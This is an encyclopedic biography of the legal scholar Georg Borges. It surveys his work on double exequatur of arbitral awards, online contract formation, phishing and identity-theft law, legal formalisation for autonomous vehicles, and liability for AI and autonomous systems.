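# Georg Borges: career and work in civil law and legal informatics

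## From arbitration law to internet contracts and online fraud

Georg Borges is a German legal scholar who works on civil law and the law of computing. *Prof. Dr. Georg Borges*, an undated profile from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists Borges as holder of the chair of civil law, legal informatics, German and international business law and legal theory at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, and as managing director of its Institute of Legal Informatics. *Professor Dr. Georg Borges*, an entry in the German Research Foundation's database, lists the same chair, and EasyChair's *IRIS26* (2026), the programme of a February 2026 legal informatics conference, also places Borges at Saarland. Borges's publications begin with international arbitration in the 1990s and move through internet contracts and online identity fraud to liability for AI.

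In Germany, civil law governs relations between private persons and firms, covering contracts, damages, property, family and inheritance. Its core is the Civil Code, in force since 1900. Legal informatics (Rechtsinformatik) is the study of how computing can represent, apply and support law, for instance by turning the conditions for a welfare benefit into a program that checks applications. IT law, by contrast, consists of the legal rules on computers, networks, data and software, including online contracts, data protection and IT security. German universities often teach legal informatics and IT law together, and KIT lists both as Borges's fields.

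A German law career starts with two state examinations. The first follows several years of university study, and the second follows about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms. Only the second qualifies someone to become a judge or lawyer. Someone who wants to teach also writes a doctoral thesis and then a second major thesis, the Habilitation, which traditionally qualifies a scholar for a professorship. A university, normally not the one where the scholar completed the Habilitation, may then offer a chair. The process is slow. For example, a CV that Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2023) published for another of its law professors lists the first examination in 1991, the doctorate in 1995, the second examination in 1996, the Habilitation in 2003 and the first professorship in 2004.

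Borges's doctoral thesis came out as a book in 1997, and the University of Cologne accepted his Habilitation thesis in 2002. Where he studied and which university awarded his doctorate are unconfirmed. VIAF's *Borges, Georg*, an authority record of the kind librarians use to tell authors apart, links his name to "Konstanz, Univ" without explaining the link, which could refer to the doctorate.

### The doctoral thesis and the 2009 ruling

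The thesis deals with a problem that arises after an arbitration. Suppose two firms agree to have private arbitrators, rather than a court, settle their disputes, and the loser does not pay. The winner cannot seize assets with the arbitral award alone, so it asks a state court to declare the award enforceable. Lawyers call that court decision an exequatur. If the winner gets one in California but the loser's money is in Germany, the winner might ask a German court to enforce the Californian decision instead of the award behind it. This is called a double exequatur because the German court would be granting an exequatur for an exequatur.

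Since 1984 German courts had allowed this in some cases, against the view of most commentators. Anderegg (1989), discussing a February 1984 decision of the English High Court, doubted whether such an action was admissible at all. Borges (1997) examined the question in *Das Doppelexequatur von Schiedssprüchen*, a book of more than 450 pages.

In his thesis, Borges discusses two practical advantages for a creditor of enforcing the court judgment that confirms an arbitral award instead of the award itself. The court may add an order to pay interest that the award lacks, and a creditor who enforces only the award loses that interest. The creditor can also save translation costs, since they may not have to submit the award. However, the creditor ends up with several enforceable titles for one debt, so the debtor needs protection against paying twice.

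A harder problem is that German law applies different tests to awards and judgments. The main list of grounds for refusing a foreign award is in Article V of the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on arbitral awards, while the list for foreign judgments is in section 328 of the German Code of Civil Procedure. Borges goes through the possible defects of an award (such as an invalid arbitration agreement, an arbitrator with ties to one party, a party that never received notice of the proceedings, or an award without reasons) and compares whether each would prevent enforcement of the award itself and of a foreign judgment on it. If a defect would block the award but not the judgment, the creditor can avoid a safeguard by relying on the judgment.

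The final chapter considers two ways a court might close the detour. The court could read section 328 more narrowly than its wording because the rule's purpose requires it, which German lawyers call a teleological reduction. Or, when the direct procedure is plainly better, it could refuse to hear the creditor for lack of a legitimate interest in the detour.

A separate chapter covers the United States, where, under the doctrine of merger, an arbitral award dissolves into the judgment that confirms it and only the judgment remains. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest court in civil matters, relied on this doctrine in March 1984 when it let a creditor enforce a New York judgment confirming a New York award. By the same reasoning, nobody could enforce the award itself in Germany after it was confirmed. Yet in May 1984 another panel of the same court allowed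 a creditor to do so, which left creditors free to choose whichever route suited them.

Twenty-five years later, the Federal Court of Justice abandoned its own ruling. In BGH (2009), a Californian court had confirmed an arbitral award by adopting all of the arbitrator's findings and ordering the defendant to pay. Two lower German courts allowed the Californian judgment to be enforced. On 2 July 2009, the Federal Court of Justice dismissed the claim, holding that double exequatur of awards is inadmissible even where the first country follows the doctrine of merger.

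The court reasoned that German law already forbids double exequatur for ordinary judgments, because creditors could otherwise get round the German conditions for recognition, and it found no special reason to treat awards differently. It thought a debtor should not have to face more than one enforcement procedure in the same country. With two routes open, a creditor who lost on the first could try again on the second, because the two cases formally concern different things. If the German court had to check the Article V grounds anyway, the detour brought no benefit. The court added that the 1998 reform of arbitration law had concentrated the enforcement of awards in the higher regional courts, while the detour would send the same questions, and more of them, to lower courts without that specialisation. It did not find the saving in translation costs persuasive where the protection of the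 debtor was at stake.

The court conceded that the answer might be different if the foreign judges had examined the facts and the law entirely afresh, which the Californian court had not done.

Several of these points had appeared in the thesis twelve years earlier: the debtor facing several titles, the mismatch between the two sets of conditions, and the translation costs. But the published reasons cite many commentators and not Borges, so they give no ground for crediting the thesis with the change.

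### Cologne: standard terms and electronic contracts

Borges's only confirmed post before Bochum was at the Institute for Banking Law of the University of Cologne. He thanks its director, Norbert Horn, as "my revered teacher" in the preface to *Die Inhaltskontrolle von Verbraucherverträgen* (Borges, 2000), dated November 1999. The book concerns unfair terms in contracts between businesses and consumers, and a conflict that a 1993 European directive had brought into German law, and has little to do with arbitration.

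Until then, German courts had judged standard terms by whether they were fair to the typical customer. The directive also required courts to consider the circumstances in which the particular contract was made. Borges considered this almost the opposite of the German starting point and proposed a two-stage test. A court first asks whether the clause is fair to the typical customer. If it is, the court then asks whether the circumstances make it unfair to this particular consumer, for instance because the seller exploited the consumer's inexperience. Favourable circumstances cannot rescue a clause that fails the first stage.

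*Verträge im elektronischen Geschäftsverkehr*, Borges's Habilitation thesis, deals with online contracts. The 2007 edition is an unchanged second edition of the 2002 Cologne thesis and has 1,052 pages, according to the national library's record (Borges, 2007). The subtitle lists five subjects: conclusion of contract, evidence, form, location and applicable law. Much of the book compares German and United States law.

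A contract under German law needs two matching declarations of intent (Willenserklärungen), statements meant to have legal effect, usually an offer and an acceptance. Online, it is not always obvious which statement is the offer. If a web shop makes an offer by displaying a camera at a price, every customer who clicks "order" has a contract, even after the cameras have sold out. If the page only invites customers to make offers, the shop can still decline them. Borges sorts the cases by criteria such as the seller's risk of liability and interest in checking the buyer's credit, and treats software downloads, database access and the shipping of goods separately. The separation makes sense because physical stock can run out, which is rarely a concern with downloads.

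Under section 130 of the Civil Code, a declaration to someone who is not present takes effect when it reaches that person. Suppose a customer e-mails an order to a dealer at ten on Saturday evening. The message arrives at once in the mailbox the dealer uses for orders, but nobody ever opens it.

In Borges's view, a message arrives when it is stored, so the order reaches the dealer on Saturday at ten. The message must actually be stored, so an order that the mail server rejects has not arrived. Borges deals separately with whether business hours matter for meeting a deadline.

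Under the competing view, the order takes effect when the dealer could normally be expected to look at it. If the dealer closes for the weekend, the order takes effect on Monday morning.

Neither view requires anyone to read the message. The views lead to different results if the customer sends a withdrawal on Sunday at noon. Section 130 lets a withdrawal cancel a declaration only if it arrives earlier or at the same time. If a message arrives when it is stored, the order took effect on Saturday and the withdrawal is too late. If both messages arrive on Monday morning, the withdrawal cancels the order. Even on the first view, the order is only an offer, which the customer can no longer withdraw and which lapses if the dealer does not accept it in time.

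In October 2022, the Federal Court of Justice addressed part of the question in a dispute between businesses. It held that an e-mail ready for retrieval on the recipient's server during normal business hours arrives at that moment, whether or not anyone retrieves it. This fits the storage view, but the competing view leads to much the same result on a weekday morning, and the ruling does not settle the Saturday evening case.

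In American law, by contrast, the offeror generally bears the risk that an acceptance gets lost. Under the mailbox rule, an acceptance generally takes effect on dispatch, so it can create a contract even if it never arrives. The rule developed for letters and has an exception for direct two-way connections such as the telephone. Borges examines whether the rule or the exception applies to e-mail and the web.

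The other four subjects follow from the same change of medium. A disputed contract has to be proved. American courts first decide whether to admit a computer record, applying rules on hearsay, authenticity and originals, while in Germany the dispute was mainly about whether a file counts as a document or only as an object for the judge to inspect. Some contracts are valid only in writing, which in Germany traditionally meant a handwritten signature, and Borges asks how far an electronic signature meets this requirement. It is also unclear where a declaration was made when the customer is in Cologne, the seller in Texas and the server in Ireland. On applicable law, Borges starts from the position that the traditional rules for choosing between legal systems also govern internet contracts.

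All of this assumes a person on each side, but the later work at Saarland does not. A consortium there is building a software agent that concludes contracts fully automatically, according to the science news service idw.

### Bochum: phishing and identity theft

Borges later held a chair at Ruhr-Universität Bochum for civil law and German and international commercial and business law, with an emphasis on media and information technology law. The exact dates are unconfirmed, but Borges signed a statement to the Bundestag as holder of the chair in March 2007 and was still at the Bochum law faculty in April 2008.

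In those years the question was more often who had really sent an e-mail than when it arrived. Borges co-founded the working group on identity protection on the internet (Arbeitsgruppe Identitätsschutz im Internet, a-i3), which brought together lawyers and security engineers, and became spokesman of its board. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Wie sicher Internetportale sind* (2008) announced the group's third joint symposium with the Federal Office for Information Security, on authentication and liability, with the planned electronic identity card as the main topic. The intended audience included practitioners from banks, online retail, the courts and the police.

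*Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (Borges 2007) explains how phishing worked. It had appeared on a mass scale in 2004. In its first form, a forged e-mail led a bank's customer to an imitation of the bank's website, where the customer typed in the PIN and a TAN, a one-time number that authorises a single transfer. The fraudster then used both on the real site. By 2007 most of the damage came from trojans, malicious programs on the customer's own computer. Some recorded keystrokes. In other attacks the fraudster intercepted data between the customer and the bank, or changed the amount and the receiving account while the customer was logged in. Borges cited industry figures according to which the number of phishing sites had roughly quadrupled in the year to December 2006, and added that little was known about the number of victims or the size of the losses.

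The Bundestag was considering a bill on computer crime. No German court had yet ruled on whether phishing was punishable, because the perpetrators mostly acted from abroad and the police rarely caught them. Scholars agreed that a successful forged transfer was computer fraud, but disagreed about the earlier steps. Many prosecutors thought that merely sending a phishing e-mail was not an offence, while Borges agreed with those who considered an e-mail disguised as a bank's to be a forgery of data. It was also unclear whether capturing passwords with a keystroke logger was a crime. Borges wanted the law to cover these early steps clearly so that the police could act before any money moved. He thought the bill covered them well enough that a special phishing offence was unnecessary.

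The objection concerned another part of the bill, the new section 202c of the Criminal Code, which also punished making or distributing programs whose purpose is to spy out or intercept data. Network administrators use such programs every day. A password scanner, for example, can help either a security officer or an intruder find weak passwords. The draft section covered programs that also had lawful purposes, and it was enough if the developer accepted that someone might misuse them. Borges proposed to limit the offence to programs primarily suited to crime and to people who act with intent or positive knowledge. The provision became law in 2007 without these limits in its text. In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted it narrowly to cover only programs developed or altered in order to commit such offences, which excludes ordinary dual-use tools.

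Even when a fraudster is found and punished, that does not return the money, so civil law has to determine who bears the loss. If a stranger orders a transfer with a customer's PIN and TAN, the customer has made no declaration of intent. The bank has paid out without an order and cannot charge the customer's account, so at first it bears the loss. The bank may then claim damages, arguing that the customer was careless with the PIN. This is fault-based liability, a duty to pay that arises only if someone acted intentionally or carelessly. The parties often fight mainly over the burden of proof, the rule that decides which party loses if a disputed fact cannot be established. The bank can see only that someone entered the right codes, and the customer can rarely show that it was someone else.

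The Federal Court of Justice decided two cases of this kind during the debate. In the first, decided in May 2011, a man had used his wife's eBay account without her knowledge to auction a set of bar furnishings, and the bidder sued her. The court held that she was not bound, because leaving a password where another person can find it does not by itself bind the account holder to that person's declarations. In the second, decided in April 2012, a bank customer had entered ten TANs on a forged page despite the bank's warning against doing so, and a stranger later transferred 5,000 euros out of the account. The customer had not ordered the transfer but bore the whole loss for having been careless, since ordinary carelessness was enough under the law at the time.

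So a victim of identity theft was not bound by the fraudster's transaction but could still owe damages for it. New rules based on a European directive shifted more of the risk to banks for payments made from the end of October 2009. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer is fully liable only for gross negligence or worse. Under the 2009 rules, a customer who was merely careless owed at most 150 euros.

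Borges's 2007 statement was about punishment and takes no position on how a bank and its customer should share a loss. His publications on the civil side, as listed by VIAF, include an overview of the legal questions of phishing, a book on identity theft and a study of liability in connection with electronic proof of identity. A card that is harder to forge protects its holder, but it also makes a court more likely to believe that the holder acted, which harms the holder if the technology fails. Borges expected such failures. In *Künftige Entwicklung von Identitätsmissbrauch und Identitätsdiebstahl* (2011), a chapter of the co-authored book on identity theft, he forecast that criminals would sooner or later attack every service that promised them a profit and would get round every safeguard that lacked a provable level of security.

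According to KIT's profile, Borges was also a judge at the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, whose district includes Bochum, from 2012 to 2015. German law treats full professors of law at its universities as qualified for judicial office, and some serve as appeal court judges while holding their chairs. The higher regional courts mostly hear civil and criminal appeals, and the 1998 reform also made them responsible for the enforcement of arbitral awards.

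## The chair and the Institute of Legal Informatics at Saarland University

Borges moved from Bochum to Saarbrücken no later than October 2016, but the exact year is unconfirmed. The Institut für Rechtsinformatik's programme for its annual meeting on 25 October 2016, *Jahrestagung des Instituts für Rechtsinformatik*, lists a report by Borges as managing director. The full German title of his chair is Lehrstuhl für Bürgerliches Recht, Rechtsinformatik, deutsches und internationales Wirtschaftsrecht sowie Rechtstheorie. A job advertisement by Universität des Saarlandes with a deadline of 18 October 2026 still gives this title with his name.

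Hessel's *Das Institut für Rechtsinformatik* traces the chair to the federal government's 1984 decision to move juris, the company that runs its legal database, to Saarbrücken. A donors' association then funded a chair in legal informatics there, on condition that it cooperate with juris. The chair was established in 1988, and Maximilian Herberger was its first holder.

Herberger later founded the institute. For years it mainly studied how lawyers could use computers to do their traditional work better. Borges's earlier work on e-mail orders and phishing had mostly been IT law, and in Saarbrücken he took on legal informatics as well. The institute also built the Federal Constitutional Court's website in 1999, and it still runs a service that alerts subscribers when the Federal Court of Justice publishes the full text of a decision, often long after the court announces it.

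The undated Saarland University profile *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Christoph Sorge* lists six directors of the institute: Sorge, Borges, Cole, Cossalter, Herberger and Weth. Sorge, a computer scientist, holds a second chair of legal informatics, which juris endowed. In German institutes with several directors, the managing director usually handles day-to-day business and represents the institute. How the six directors in Saarbrücken divide the work is unconfirmed, but Hessel writes that Borges has led the institute since Herberger retired.

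### Teaching and offices

Law students in Saarbrücken can choose IT law and legal informatics as their specialisation, which counts towards the first examination. The institute added a certificate in these subjects in the winter of 2016 and a one-year master's degree (LL.M.) in information technology and law in the winter of 2019. The degree was open to graduates of any subject (Universität des Saarlandes, 2019), with lawyers learning the technical basics and computer scientists the legal ones. According to Hessel, the programme had seven times as many students in its third year as in its first. The slides of the talk *Europäische KI- und Datenregulierung* (Borges, 2023) also list a summer school in IT law and legal informatics.

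More recently, Borges, Sorge and Dimitrios Linardatos have taught courses that show law students how to use generative AI and which mistakes to avoid (Saarland University, 2026). In September 2026 the institute presented a free toolbox with about a dozen AI applications for legal writing. Borges estimates that its automated search for supporting references saves 70 to 80 percent of the working time. In his example in idw's *Wie KI juristische Arbeit erleichtert* (2026), most of the remaining time went to checking, as inserting 200 references into an article took one hour and checking them took three days.

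Borges has served on the board of the EDV-Gerichtstag, a German association on computing in the justice system, and on the administrative board of the Stiftung Datenschutz, a German federal foundation for data protection. Lawyers founded the EDV-Gerichtstag in Saarbrücken in 1992, partly because the authorities planned to give judges terminals on a mainframe and some judges wanted their own PCs. The slides of December 2023 list both offices, as does KIT's profile. The profile probably dates from 2018 to 2020, since it describes as current an EU expert group membership that Borges held in those years. It is unconfirmed when he took up the two offices and whether he still holds them in 2026.

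### A simulated trial about contracts between machines

Borges's team invented the Regional Court of Südlingen for a simulated trial, with judgment set for 28 June 2024 in the rooms of the Frankfurt local court. According to Universität des Saarlandes' *Labor für KI-Recht* (2024), real judges, lawyers and expert witnesses argued the case over several months. Florian Conradi, a judge at the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt, presided. The project took more than 1,000 hours of work and produced several hundred pages of documents and several hours of film.

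The trial was part of the Industrie 4.0 Legal Testbed, which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs funded with several million euros. "Industrie 4.0" is the German term for production in which networked machines coordinate with each other. Two Fraunhofer institutes and the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security in Bochum worked on software agents that find business partners, negotiate, and conclude and perform contracts, while Borges's team worked on the legal questions. According to a product sheet by Fraunhofer IML, the logistics institute that led the project, the engineers also built in a disruption with technical and legal consequences.

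Borges devised the dispute to raise as many open questions as possible. The university's announcements describe only in outline how machines make agreements on an online platform, report defects and trigger orders or payments. In an invented example of this kind of problem, a factory's software agent orders 5,000 bearings from a supplier's agent, but the factory needs only 500 and refuses to pay for the rest.

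The supplier first has to show that the factory is a party to this contract. In Fraunhofer IML's *When machines negotiate with machines*, Borges explains that machines cannot have rights or duties under German law, so they cannot conclude contracts themselves or be liable. The simplest solution is to treat the agent's message as the factory's own declaration of intent. The Federal Court of Justice took this approach in a 2012 case about a flight booked online, holding that the declaration comes from the person or firm using the computer system, not from the system.

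That is convincing for a booking site, where someone has fixed in advance what the program will accept. It is less obvious for an agent that negotiates, because nobody at the factory decided to buy 5,000 bearings. Still, the factory chose to use the agent and could have capped its orders, while the supplier could not see how it worked. An alternative is to treat the agent like a human representative, who binds the principal only within the authority given. But a human who exceeds that authority can be personally liable to the other side, while software has no money to pay damages.

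Even if the contract binds the factory, the factory might try to withdraw from it because of a mistake. In January 2005 the Federal Court of Justice allowed an online seller to do this after a software fault had changed the intended price of a notebook computer from 2,650 euros to 245. The factory's position is much weaker if the agent transmitted its order correctly but had forecast demand badly, because German law does not normally let someone withdraw from a contract over a miscalculation behind it.

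A supplier who sues for the price also has to prove the agreement, and the only evidence may be two sets of log files. In its 2024 announcement, the university points to blockchain technology, which stores records on several servers and protects them cryptographically against tampering. This helps if one side claims that the other changed the order afterwards, but not if a sensor recorded a delivery that never arrived, because the technology protects false entries too.

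If a delivery fails and the buyer's production stops, a court may have to decide who pays for the loss. In German contract law, the party in breach generally has to show that it was not at fault. A firm is liable for the carelessness of employees it uses to perform a contract, but a program cannot be careless in the legal sense. The court would therefore have to examine the conduct of the people behind the program, for instance whether the firm tested it properly or ignored earlier errors.

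The Südlingen court's decision and its grounds are unconfirmed. The 2024 announcement appeared three days before the date of the judgment. Saarland University's *Study uses simulation to predict how smart contracts might be handled* (2026) announces a presentation of the results in Frankfurt on 18 March 2026 but does not give the outcome.

The same text calls the trial the first experiment of its kind in Germany, but this can be true only of its subject, since the method is older. Three decades earlier, the book *Die Simulationsstudie Rechtspflege* (1994) presented a simulation study in the justice system as a new way of designing technology. Researchers use the method where there are no real judgments to study. *Simulation Studies in Cybersecurity and Data Protection Law*, from the German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE, describes trials held for this reason with real judges and fictitious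 cases.

A simulated judgment binds nobody, and no higher court can review it. It shows how one panel reasoned about facts that Borges chose for their difficulty, so it is weak evidence of how often such disputes will arise or how another court would decide. The participants also disclosed everything, whereas a real company might fight to keep its agent's logs secret. The exercise is more informative about procedure. Lawyers can see which facts the expert could not reconstruct and which contract clause would have avoided the argument, and engineers can change what their agents record before real money is at stake.

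In 2024 the university expected a real case of this kind in about a decade at the earliest, once smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, had become common. Singapore's Court of Appeal had already decided a simpler case in 2020, about cryptocurrency trades that programs had concluded at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, and let the trades stand. This approach works for a program with fixed rules, but less well for an agent whose choices its developer could not foresee.

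By 2026 the forecast of a decade looks too long. AI agents now carry out lengthy computer tasks on their own, and an agent that orders goods from an ordinary web shop needs no smart contract, so a dispute could arise without the technology on which the forecast depended. Saarland University wrote in March 2026 that contracts without human involvement would soon be part of everyday life for many companies, though the simulated case still had no real counterpart. Smaller firms may take longer. ZEVEDI's *Smart Contracts* (2026), a guide from the same month, introduces their managers to the basics of the subject.

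### From court decisions to logical formulas

Another of the institute's projects, with the Center for Juris-Informatics in Tokyo, is meant to help machines follow the law. *ChatGPT und die Normen für autonomes Fahren* (Universität des Saarlandes, 2025) explains that the researchers extract rules from court decisions and other legal sources, put them in order and express them in a logical language that an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, can apply. Borges's team looks for traffic rules that courts apply but no statute spells out. The Tokyo team under Ken Satoh tries to automate the search with ChatGPT.

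The cooperation goes back at least to December 2022, when Borges, Satoh and Erich Schweighofer of the University of Vienna chaired a workshop in Saarbrücken. The workshop accompanied JURIX 2022, an international conference on legal knowledge systems. In the preface to *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), the three call the formalisation of legal norms one of the most traditional goals of legal informatics. They add that two basic problems remain unsolved, namely which formal language is expressive enough and how exactly to turn the legal text into a formula.

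Lawyers rarely write logic, which is part of the difficulty. In a paper for the workshop, Ha-Thanh Nguyen and colleagues, including Satoh, argue that lawyers need a huge amount of time to understand logical expressions and write formulas. They propose that lawyers draw trees of yes-or-no questions instead. For a will under Vietnamese law, one question is whether the person making it is a natural person. If the answer is no, there is no right to make a will.

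Section 6 of the German road traffic regulations can illustrate the path from judgment to formula. A driver who wants to pass an obstacle on the left must let oncoming vehicles through first. Suppose a court rules that a driver did not have to wait because the road beside a parked van was wide enough for both cars to pass safely. The wording of section 6 contains no such condition, so the judgment adds something to it. The general rule behind the decision is that a driver passing an obstacle must give way to an oncoming vehicle if there is not enough room for both to pass safely. In logical notation:

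Passing(x, o) ∧ Oncoming(y, x) ∧ ¬Room(x, y, o) → O(GiveWay(x, y))

Here x is the driver's car, o the obstacle and y the oncoming vehicle. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The O means "it is obligatory that" and comes from deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. Without it, the formula would mean that drivers always give way, and a single driver who didn't would make it false.

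To automate the first step, a program has to separate the sentences in a judgment that state a rule from those that describe the accident. Fungwacharakorn, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-of-Thoughts Prompting (LoT)*, tried this on 15 German decisions about section 6. In their method, a user divides the search into steps, a language model proposes criteria for each step, and only the candidates that pass move on to the next. They also tested the method on Japanese bar examination questions, where the task was to find the relevant articles of the Civil Code. The model filtered the articles by keywords, then by meaning, and finally checked whether each remaining article helped to answer the question. About 84 percent of the articles it retrieved were correct, and it found about 84 percent of the relevant ones. This was better overall than the best systems in a 2024 competition on the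 same task. The result does not carry over directly to judgments, which are not already divided into rules as a code is.

The formula also does not define "safely", its hardest word. Like "reasonable", the term is open-textured, meaning that it is clear in many cases but no definition settles all of them in advance. A car needs something it can measure. The test could be whether the free width of the road is at least the width of both vehicles plus a safety margin, but the right margin depends on speed, ice, and whether the oncoming vehicle is a lorry or a child on a bicycle.

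The researchers address this by studying how courts have applied such terms and turning the results into narrower rules. If a court finds a margin of half a metre too small on an icy road, that becomes a rule for icy roads. As decisions accumulate, the open term becomes more specific, but they never define it completely. Courts mainly see situations that ended in a dispute, and one court may accept a margin that another rejects. In Germany a decision generally does not bind other courts in later cases, so a rule taken from a single judgment may not be settled law.

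A correct formula can still fail in the car if the system interprets the rule differently from the law. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, who presented their attempt to formalise part of German traffic law at the 2022 workshop, call this the congruence problem. For example, the car has to identify oncoming vehicles from sensor data, and it may classify a vehicle that is reversing out of a driveway differently from a judge.

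The difficulty is smaller where the law uses ages, dates or income limits, as many administrative rules do. Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, reports that Germany's federal and state digital ministers have approved a three-year trial of machine-readable law, starting in early 2027, to simplify and automate administrative procedures. An authority can also pass a doubtful application to an official. When a car approaches a parked van, there is no time to refer the decision to a person, so its developers must decide beforehand what it does when it is unclear how the rules apply. They could, for example, program it to wait unless it can establish that there is enough room.

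## Liability for autonomous systems and AI

Borges began publishing on self-driving cars in 2016, with a paper for the legal informatics symposium IRIS and the journal article *Haftung für selbstfahrende Autos* (Borges, 2016). Two years later he extended this work to autonomous systems in general, meaning machines or programs that choose their actions without a human deciding each step. He still teaches the subject, and the outline of his summer 2026 lecture course, *Gliederung der Vorlesung Zivilrechtliche Aspekte der künstlichen Intelligenz*, has a separate part on liability for autonomous systems.

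What first drew Borges to the topic is unconfirmed, but his texts explain why he thinks it matters. In *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge im Straßenverkehr*, an article from about 2020, he writes that nobody can trace a particular movement of such a machine directly to a human decision, while the law has traditionally assumed that only humans control behaviour. He thinks the debate rightly concentrates on cars because they matter in practice and make the questions easy to picture. His lecture slides also use the March 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but his first articles on the topic are two years older.

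Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, authorities approve vehicles for their technical properties, while traffic rules govern how drivers behave. In a self-driving car, behaviour becomes a property of the vehicle. A 2016 amendment allowed automated systems that meet international technical standards or that the driver can override or switch off. Belgium and Sweden had wanted to recognise the machine as a driver, but they could not persuade the working group. Borges considered the override no lasting solution, since a highly automated car is meant to drive without anyone standing ready to take over. The authorities would instead have to predict how a car will behave in traffic before approving it, which is much harder than testing technical properties such as its brakes. A later amendment, in force since 2022, lets an automated system take the driver's place under certain conditions.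 Approved cars will still cause accidents, and liability law determines who pays for them.

### A delivery robot injures a passer-by

Suppose a parcel company's delivery robot, moving along a pavement at walking pace, mistakes a passer-by's grey coat for part of a wall and knocks her over, breaking her wrist. The company had maintained the robot properly, the manufacturer had tested it carefully, and she did nothing wrong.

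She has no contract with either firm, so she cannot claim for breach of contract. Linardatos (2025), in *Digitale Dienste analog gedacht*, points to this gap and adds that it is a particular problem where several firms contribute to a product. She can therefore rely only on the rules on harm between strangers.

German law generally requires fault for liability. Here nobody acted intentionally or carelessly, so nobody pays. In practice the passer-by would not know this and would have to search for a mistake in software and sensor data that belong to other people. Since 1968, German courts have helped injured people a little by requiring the manufacturer to prove that it was not careless, but only after the injured person has proved that the product was defective. Another rule makes a company liable for people it sends out to do a job, unless it chose and supervised them carefully, but the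 wording of this rule does not cover robots.

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. One wrong movement does not necessarily prove a defect. In *AI systems and product liability* (2021), Borges does not treat every misbehaviour of an AI system as a defect, whereas Friedrich Graf von Westphalen does. In the conference volume *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019), Jean-Sébastien Borghetti discusses several possible tests. A court could compare the robot with a reasonable human, with another algorithm in the same situation, or with the overall record of other algorithms. A human would have recognised the coat, so the robot fails the first test. If it injures fewer people per kilometre than its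 rivals, it passes the last, and the passer-by receives no compensation. Even if she proves a defect, the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered it when the robot went on sale, given the state of science and technology.

The law firm Osborne Clarke uses a similar example, a service robot that spills hot coffee on a café customer, and asks how anyone could prove that the AI made a mistake.

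Strict liability avoids this question. Whoever runs a particular source of danger pays for the harm it causes, and the injured person has to prove only that it caused the harm. As the trade publisher carhs explains, Germany applies this principle to cars and nuclear power stations. But German law applies strict liability only in listed cases, not as a general rule. The list includes keepers of cars, but it has traditionally excluded vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour. A 2021 reform brought slow autonomous road vehicles back in, though a small pavement robot may not meet its conditions. If the robot falls outside the rule, the passer-by bears her own loss, whereas she could have claimed under strict liability if the parcel company's van had hit her.

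### Borges's proposal

Borges sets out his solution in *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, a book chapter with references up to August 2021. He would keep fault-based liability and add strict liability in its narrowest form, which he calls causal liability. The injured person would have to show that the system caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that anybody made a mistake.

The operator of the system would be liable, and Borges includes the producer only where it, rather than the operator, plays the central role in controlling the risk. A farmer who sets a field robot's routes and working hours has considerable control over the risk, but the owner of a self-driving car may have almost none, because the manufacturer writes the software, updates it remotely and decides which roads the car can use. In the delivery robot example, the parcel company would normally pay and could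 then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The chapter's summary does not limit the proposal to especially dangerous machines. That makes the rule simple, but it could make a private person liable when a guest trips over a robot vacuum cleaner. Borges also examines the comparison with animals. Under German law, the keeper of a pet is strictly liable, while someone who keeps an animal for work can escape liability by proving that they took proper care. Applied to robots, this distinction would burden private owners more than businesses. Renate Schaub, a scholar whom Borges cites, also distinguishes between private and commercial operators.

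Strict liability does not help the injured person much if the operator has no money. Borges's contribution to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* therefore discusses compulsory insurance, separately for operators and manufacturers. Car insurance is the obvious model. The car's keeper must have it, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

Borges also discusses compensation funds, which the European Parliament suggested in a 2017 resolution on robotics. A fund can compensate victims where insurance is missing, as Germany's fund for traffic victims does when a driver flees or is uninsured. It could also replace liability, so that injured people claim from the fund and nobody has to establish who was responsible. Borges considers the possible advantages of this but also sees disadvantages. One likely problem is that careful manufacturers end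 up paying for careless ones unless contributions reflect each firm's accident record. He also considers how funds could be used during the transition to autonomous systems, when insurers have few past claims on which to base premiums.

### Objections

The most serious objection is to the choice of the operator as the liable party. In the same volume, Gerhard Wagner describes a shift of control from users to manufacturers and discusses the manufacturer as the "best cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply. The manufacturer chooses the sensors, trains the software and sees the data from every accident, while the owner of a driverless car can only decide whether to use it. If the owner's insurer pays, the manufacturer may bear the cost only through lower sales.

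Borges's control test answers much of this objection, because it makes the manufacturer strictly liable in exactly those cases where the user has little control. The two approaches differ most where control is shared. The parcel company decides where and how often its robot drives, and its name is on the side, so the passer-by knows whom to sue, while the faulty component may come from a supplier on another continent. If liability depends on who plays the "central role", the parties may litigate over that role, and an injured person could sue the wrong firm first. Making the operator liable in every case, with the producer as an additional defendant, would reduce that risk.

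*Liability for Autonomous Systems* lists several other scholars who considered existing German law sufficient or saw no pressing need to change it, mostly in writings on automated driving. They have a good case for cars, because the keeper is already strictly liable and insured, so an injured pedestrian gets compensation whether a human or a computer was driving. But the argument does not apply to a pavement robot or a surgical system, for which German law has no comparable rule.

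A more radical idea is to make the system itself liable. McDonald (2023), in *AI Systems and Liability*, argues for limited legal personhood for AI, and the European Parliament had raised the possibility of "electronic persons" in its 2017 resolution. The injured person would then not have to find a responsible human. But a robot owns nothing, so she could recover damages from it only if the law also required it to have assets or insurance, which somebody would have to pay for. Legal personhood could even protect the firms behind the robot, if they could claim that the insolvent machine was the only debtor. Borges's proposal does not need to make AI a legal person, because there is always an operator or a producer to sue.

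### The Commission's expert groups and visiting posts

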